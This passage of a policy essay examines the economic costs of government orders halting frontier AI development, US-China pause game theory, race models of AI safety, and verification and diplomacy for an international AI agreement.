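No published study appears to have measured how the order affected AI funding, company valuations, hiring or customer numbers. An event study like the ones on Alibaba would not work for Anthropic because its shares did not trade on an exchange. Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, are publicly traded and own stakes in Anthropic, but they are so large that news about Anthropic explains little of the daily movement in their share prices.

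Indirect evidence suggests the order had a small effect. Anthropic kept preparing to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI released its next model within two weeks of the order's end. The order lasted only 18 days, and investors may reasonably have treated it as a dispute between one company and one administration.

A lasting effect might first appear in customers' unannounced decisions. A European bank that lost access in June may now pay for a second supplier, and an American start-up may design its product to let it switch models overnight. Both precautions would make the next order less disruptive for customers, but the developer would lose more money because customers would leave faster.

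### More than $3 trillion at stake

The June order is tiny beside the sums companies have promised to spend. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. The building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they are spending more cash than their businesses bring in.

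Such commitments make a halt expensive because a company still owes rent on an idle data centre and may have to pay for electricity it does not use. Its chips also lose value as better ones appear. If a developer has $100 billion of chips that stay useful for five years, a 90-day shutdown wastes about $5 billion of their working life. A halt to training alone would cost much less, since the developer could still use many of the chips to serve customers. If training normally used 30 per cent of the chips and the rest kept working, the waste would be about $1.5 billion.

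The losses would also spread beyond the developer. Oracle reportedly agreed in 2025 to supply OpenAI with about $300 billion of computing over roughly five years, so an order that cut OpenAI's income could leave Oracle with data centres built for a customer that couldn't pay. Oracle's lenders, the builders, the power companies and the towns expecting tax revenue would therefore have reasons to oppose a halt too. Pension funds own large stakes in all five companies, so millions of voters have an interest in their share prices.

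Companies would fight a halt politically to protect their investments. When Nvidia lost its H20 sales in China, it had plenty of other customers, but in a general halt it would have none to turn to. Companies would lobby hardest before a law passed and again after the first few weeks of a halt, when the danger seemed less urgent and losses were growing.

However, large investors do not always side with the developer. Amazon had a stake in Anthropic, but its warning still set off the June order. An investor in several companies may also welcome a rule that applies to all of them, because a serious accident at one could ruin the others.

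Data centres also give the government leverage, because a company can take its plans to another country before it builds but cannot move a finished data centre out of Texas. Once it has paid for the building, it has to accept terms it would have refused earlier, which economists call a hold-up problem. Investors know this, so they want protection before they build. The $3 trillion therefore makes a halt easier to enforce but harder for politicians to choose, and the second effect is probably larger in a democracy.

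### How a government could lower the cost

A government can reduce these costs without giving up the power to act, mainly by making its behaviour easier to predict.

If a government publishes the trigger for a halt, companies know in advance what would cause one. For example, a law might let officials suspend a model that gives substantial help with biological weapons in an agreed test. Investors could then estimate the risk for each company, and a developer could lower its risk by improving its safeguards. The June 2026 order came with no such standard. A published trigger may miss a danger nobody foresaw. A government could keep a reserve power for such cases, but any halt under it would end after a few days unless a court or legislature extended it.

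Time limits reduce the largest possible loss, which in the arithmetic above mattered more than the chance of intervention. A lender can plan for a 60-day halt by asking the developer to keep enough cash for two months of rent, but it can't plan that way for a halt that lasts until officials are satisfied. A danger may last longer than 60 days, so the government needs a way to renew the order. It should have to produce new evidence each time, because investors will treat the limit as meaningless if renewal becomes automatic.

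The right to appeal makes the other promises believable, because somebody outside the government can enforce them. Parliament played this role in North and Weingast's account of England, and few Chinese companies have a similar protection. An appeal need not delay the halt if the order stays in force while a judge considers the case. Compensating companies that lose money despite obeying every rule would also help, and it would weaken the lobby against a halt. But it would be very expensive, and a developer that expected the government to cover its losses might take less care to avoid a dangerous result.

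None of this is likely to reassure investors quickly. British lenders stayed nervous for decades after 1688, and Chinese share prices did not recover when officials declared the campaign's work complete. A government that wants a halt to do little economic damage should pass the law well before it expects to need it, and follow its own rules the first time it uses them.

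## What the power to stop companies means for agreements between rival states

Private companies do most frontier AI development, so a treaty to slow it would achieve little unless each government could make its own companies obey. A government that has agreed to a joint halt wants assurance that its rival's halt will happen and will last, whereas investors want assurance that a government won't halt a company without good reason.

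### Negotiating at home and abroad

Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) describes international negotiation as a game that leaders play at two levels. They bargain with foreign governments, and they also have to get the deal accepted at home by a legislature or any other group that could block it. Putnam calls the range of deals that would be accepted at home a country's "win-set". Two countries can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

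Putnam also distinguishes two ways of breaking a deal. A government defects voluntarily when it cheats because it expects to gain, and involuntarily when it wants to keep its promise but can't. A president who signed a pause and then lost in court to a developer would be defecting involuntarily. So would a government whose officials couldn't find all the chips. State capacity makes involuntary defection less likely but doesn't prevent voluntary defection.

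The power to stop companies can be a handicap in negotiations. An American negotiator can refuse a concession by saying that the Senate would never ratify it. Putnam noted that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship can't make that excuse convincingly. The government best able to carry out a halt may therefore face demands for larger concessions to secure one.

A second difficulty is the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the problem is worse when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A government that puts officials inside its developers' data centres might be preparing to stop training or to take it over for the military, and the officials would need much the same access for either.

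### When is it safe to pause?

A simple game shows how much an agreement depends on the rival's ability to keep its word. Suppose two governments each choose whether to pause frontier development or race. Using numbers invented for illustration, a government gets 4 points if both pause, 3 if it races while the other pauses, 2 if both race, and 0 if it pauses alone. Let p be the chance that the rival's government can and will halt its companies.

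A government that pauses gets 4 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which averages 4p. A government that races gets 3 with probability p and 2 otherwise, which averages 2 + p. Pausing is better when 4p exceeds 2 + p, which happens when p is above 2/3.

That threshold is hard to meet, because p is the chance that the rival is both able and willing to halt its companies. If a government puts the chance of ability at 90 per cent and the chance of willingness at 70 per cent, and the two are independent, p is only 63 per cent. Both governments might then race even though both would prefer a joint pause.

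| Payoffs | Pausing pays | Racing pays | Pause when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 4p | 2 + p | 2/3 |
| Pausing alone pays 1 | 1 + 3p | 2 + p | 1/2 |
| Mutual racing pays 1 | 4p | 1 + 2p | 1/2 |
| Racing against a pauser pays 5 | 4p | 2 + 3p | Never |

A government loses less by pausing alone if it can quickly discover that its rival is cheating and resume development, so the threshold falls to 1/2. The threshold falls by the same amount if governments become more afraid of the consequences of a race.

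In the last row, no value of p is high enough to make pausing the better choice. Even if the rival is certain to pause, racing is worth 5 and pausing is worth 4. More capacity to halt companies wouldn't help, because neither government would want to use it. Capacity therefore helps only where both governments prefer a mutual pause to racing while the other pauses.

Which row is closest to reality depends on what leaders believe about AI. A leader who thinks racing could end in a catastrophe for everyone has payoffs like those in the first three rows. A leader who expects the winner to gain a permanent military advantage probably has payoffs like those in the last. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House research paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), describes the US and Chinese governments as seeing AI as essential to geopolitical dominance, which points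 towards the last row.

Inspections could make an agreement worth keeping even if they didn't catch every violation. Suppose a government gets 5 by racing secretly while its rival pauses, but both get 2 if the rival finds out and resumes racing. If the chance of discovery is d, cheating yields 5 − 3d on average. Against a rival that is sure to keep its promise, pausing yields 4, so cheating is worse once d exceeds 1/3.

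### What happens without an agreement

In the pause game a government either races or stops. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead lets competitors choose how careful to be. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a careless team can beat a more skilful one. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

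A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures enmity. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds a disaster risk of ε, for an expected loss of ε/n. Teams cut safety until the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, they stay at full safety. The risk of disaster is 1 − s.

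The table applies the paper's formulas with μ set to 1.

| Competitors | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, enmity 0.5 | 0 per cent | 56 per cent | 42 per cent |
| Two, enmity 1 | 50 per cent | 67 per cent | 67 per cent |
| Five, enmity 0.5 | 60 per cent | 72 per cent | 67 per cent |
| Five, enmity 1 | 80 per cent | 83 per cent | 83 per cent |

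These percentages show that risk falls when there are fewer competitors or less hostility between them. Surprisingly, ignorance is always the safest condition, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to take risks. The percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody has measured enmity or μ for real developers.

Other research favors inspections, although this result seems to count against them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. The two results are compatible. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model have no agreement to protect, so they use information only to judge how hard they have to race, whereas firms trying to go slowly together need to know whether the other has sped up. Armstrong and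 colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

Gan's own model estimates what a binding rule might achieve while three companies progress from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that racing companies would take 18 months and face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. In the model, a common limit on research computing extends the period to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 4 per cent. The size of that reduction depends heavily on how quickly safety research is assumed to progress, but the comparison between policies is more robust. When one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partly.

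Gan points out that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to safety controls and audits in the White House accord of September 2026, but that the accord has no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. A government could turn such a pledge into a rule for every developer on its territory. But if another country's developers kept racing, the rule would be more like one company holding back alone than like all developers holding back together.

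The side that is behind may be harder to hold to an agreement. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were losing were more likely to choose unsafe development. A short game is weak evidence of how China's leaders would act. Still, a pause today would freeze an American lead, so Beijing might demand something in return, such as access to chips.

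### Does China's campaign make it a credible partner?

Beijing has arguably already shown that it can keep its side of a halt. Its 2020–2022 campaign met little resistance from the companies, so a foreign government should raise its estimate of Beijing's ability to do so.

A government's ability to stop a company doesn't guarantee that it will keep to an agreement, because it can also let the company restart. Chinese regulators resumed approving new games after about nine months without needing the consent of a court or legislature. If Beijing decided that a pause no longer suited it, developers could resume training models within hours of a phone call. The lenders North and Weingast studied had the same problem with the Stuart kings, who were powerful enough to break their promises easily.

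Beijing could also stop its well-known companies while secretly exempting a project of its own. The Soviet Union did something similar after signing the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which had no inspection system. It built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its full extent only after defectors described it, and Russia's president admitted the programme in 1992. The Soviet state's complete control over its laboratories helped it hide them.

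The same power can make companies go faster. Officials who can order Alibaba to stop a training run can also order it to lend its chips to a national project.

Some evidence weighs against the worst of these fears. The Cairo Review finds no sign that Chinese AI developers are deeply involved in the country's military industry, whereas American intelligence agencies already use American models. A secret Chinese project would therefore have to take people and chips from the open companies, and foreign intelligence services might notice. But the campaign of 2020–2022 offers little reassurance on this point, because Beijing was restraining companies for its own purposes and had promised nothing to anyone abroad. It would be much more informative if Beijing stopped an AI project it valued.

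### How far could Beijing trust Washington?

Chinese officials have their own reasons to doubt an American promise. The June order showed that Washington can act against a developer in a day, but it lasted 18 days and didn't stop training. A longer halt would have to survive in court. If the president relied on an old emergency law, a judge might suspend the order within weeks, as Judge Lin did with the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic. The United States would then have broken its promise even though the president wanted to keep it.

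Elections add another risk. A formal treaty needs the support of two thirds of the senators voting, so presidents often make agreements on their own authority, and their successors can drop them. In 2018 Trump left the nuclear agreement that President Obama had made with Iran, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Obama, left under Trump, returned under Biden and left again under Trump.

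A halt imposed by an act of Congress would be slower to put in place but harder to reverse, because passing or repealing a law normally takes both chambers and the president. But a president who disliked the law could decline to enforce it, as Trump did with the ban on TikTok.

An American promise is easier to believe in one respect, because an engineer who saw a forbidden training run could tell a senator or a newspaper, and a company that lost business to a secretly exempt rival could sue. These protections are imperfect. The National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk for years before the public found out. On the whole, though, an American promise is more likely to fail in public and a Chinese one in secret. A public failure does less harm to the other side because that side can resume its own work at once. In the game, the payoff for pausing alone would then be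 1 instead of 0.

### What verification would have to show

Verification means checking that the other party is keeping an agreement. The easiest thing to verify would be that a named developer had stopped a training run at a known site. The rival government would also want evidence that there were no large undeclared sites, that military and intelligence projects had stopped too, and that the developer had not moved its work to rented chips in a third country. Inspectors might compare the number of chips a country has made or imported with the number they can find.

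*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe applications. This would cost far less than switching everything off, but compliance would be much harder to verify with today's tools.

Inspectors would also have to catch cheating quickly. At the rate of AI progress METR reports, a developer that cheated for 30 days before inspectors caught it would gain little. After a year of cheating, its AI could do tasks about ten times as long, and inspectors might catch it too late to matter.

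Access is the main political obstacle. Wilkinson and colleagues write that China cannot accept rules that give third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. The United States would also be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors into Anthropic's data centres. However, an inspector who only checks whether a training run has stopped doesn't need the weights. Records of electricity use and of how many chips worked together on each job might be enough, and they would reveal little about how capable a model was. Revealing less about capability would also be safer, by Armstrong and colleagues' reasoning.

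Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. This shows that such access is politically possible, but it doesn't show that inspections would work for AI, because training runs are much harder to count than missiles.

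A deal between two countries would also leave others free to continue. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome, and cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. Very few of these programmes could afford a frontier training run today. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore cover most of the danger at first, but a smaller share each year as the necessary compute became cheaper.

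### Where diplomacy stands

American and Chinese officials talk about AI far more than they did a year ago, but they have not agreed to any limit on its development. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi decided to begin new safety talks. Former officials argued that the talks would also let Washington see China's advances and weaknesses (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That is a fair reason for Americans to take part, but it also gives the Chinese side a reason to say little.

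On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two sides proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Xi then visited Washington, and the governments announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. Their statements are almost identical, except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

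Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in charge, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, a gap criticised in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

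Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American limits on chips and rented compute took effect. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Bessent said the two leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He added that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American developers to keep their lead. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

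The incident channel could help a government notice a danger sooner, which is one of the slowest steps in any halt, but it isn't evidence that either side could or would stop a company. Washington's public position looks most like the last row of the payoff table, in which a government prefers to race even if its rival has paused. Xi's position is more cooperative, but China also gives up less by taking it, since the country that is behind has more to gain from slowing the leader.

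Other efforts are broader and weaker. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November has the support of six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web, they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has no power to impose a global framework for managing AI risks, but two weeks later he called for one within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported.

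*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July 2026, comes closest to addressing the problem of capacity. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Governments could build this ability to slow down before they agreed on whether to use it. The signatures also matter because engineers would have to carry out a halt, and many of those who might be ordered to do so evidently want it to be possible. The tools would do little for a treaty unless Chinese developers adopted them too, and Beijing may distrust monitoring technology from American companies.

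### Drafting an agreement before a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that binding AI rules are close to impossible in present conditions, but that a crisis could very quickly weaken resistance to them. The Chernobyl nuclear accident led to international safety norms, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter capital rules for banks. They want governments to draft treaties in advance so they don't have to negotiate from scratch during an emergency.

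According to Chatham House, governments would need to settle the purpose and main obligations of such a draft beforehand. They would divide the rest into modules, so they could use only the parts that fitted a particular crisis, and rely where possible on existing bodies to enforce them. Agreed "red lines" would trigger specific steps, such as reporting a threat that involved AI-designed biological weapons. Each country would also need domestic emergency powers with defined triggers, including powers to demand data and impose temporary restrictions. These powers would be subject to the courts and public scrutiny.

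The pause game supports part of this argument. A frightening accident would probably make continued racing look worse, so each side would need less confidence that the other would comply before pausing itself. Drafting an agreement in advance would also save time when time was short.

The precedents are less encouraging on closer examination. After Chernobyl, governments took only five months to adopt a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. It required them to report accidents, much as the new US–China channel is meant to do for AI, but didn't require them to close any reactors. A convention on the safety of nuclear plants followed in 1994. Chatham House's main example of a treaty prepared in advance is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits certain gases used in refrigeration. It was drafted years before it had political support. But it amended a treaty that already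 had working institutions, and industry had substitutes for the gases. Even so, the US Senate didn't approve it until 2022.

A crisis could also make agreement harder. If a Chinese model caused a disaster in America, Congress might demand faster American development instead of a joint pause. The paper describes a similar problem with COVID-19, where disputes over the origin of the virus damaged later cooperation. It also acknowledges that crises have not reliably produced good rules.

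The larger weakness is that a draft would leave out difficult questions about enforcement and limits on sovereignty, which Chatham House suggests governments could postpone until they approve the final text. For a halt on AI, those questions include who may enter whose data centres, which rivals would find hardest to settle during an emergency. A draft would be much more useful if it included an inspection plan that both sides had already tried out. The recommendation on domestic powers is probably the most valuable, because a president who signed even an excellent treaty would soon break it without the legal power to carry it out.

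The paper also concludes too quickly that the United States has no incentive to accept an international agreement because it can regulate its own companies. The main benefit of an agreement to Washington would be that it might slow Chinese developers, which American law can't do.

### Could state control make the race worse?

Building the power to halt companies brings governments closer to the technology, and some people fear that this would make them race harder. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, an essay on artificial general intelligence, describes a trade-off. Government control could reduce the number of organisations able to build dangerous AI, and with it the chance of an accident or misuse. But it could also replace a contest between companies with one between states that have a long history of distrust.

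The race model, though only a rough guide, shows that reducing the number of competitors does not guarantee safety. When nobody knows anyone's capability, the risk of disaster depends on the number of competitors multiplied by their enmity. If two states take over from five companies and enmity doubles from 0.5 to 1, the risk falls from 60 to 50 per cent. But if the companies' enmity had been only 0.25, the change to two hostile states would raise the risk from 20 to 50 per cent. When everyone knows everyone's capability, replacing five companies at an enmity of 0.5 with two states at 1 leaves the risk at about 67 per cent.

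Two governments could, however, negotiate in ways that five companies can't, because antitrust law doesn't stop states from agreeing to slow down. The essay's hopeful precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons while remaining enemies. But they were restricting other countries, and they kept building their own arsenals for years.

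There are already signs of the security dilemma. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the presence of Anthropic engineers at the NSA, as proof that Washington will override a company's safety limits when national security is at stake. American analysts often treat Beijing's supervision of its developers as effectively nationalisation. Each government may then tighten its control in response to the other, even if both were initially motivated by safety.

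The way a government sets up its power to halt AI development could affect how threatening that power looks to a rival. A civilian regulator that can stop a training run but can't direct research, and that publishes its orders, is harder to mistake for a weapons programme than a defence ministry with the same access. The two governments could also rehearse a halt, with each ordering a developer to suspend one large training run for a day while the other's inspectors watched. The run could then resume from its last saved copy, so the exercise would cause little disruption, and each side would learn something about whether the other could carry out a halt.
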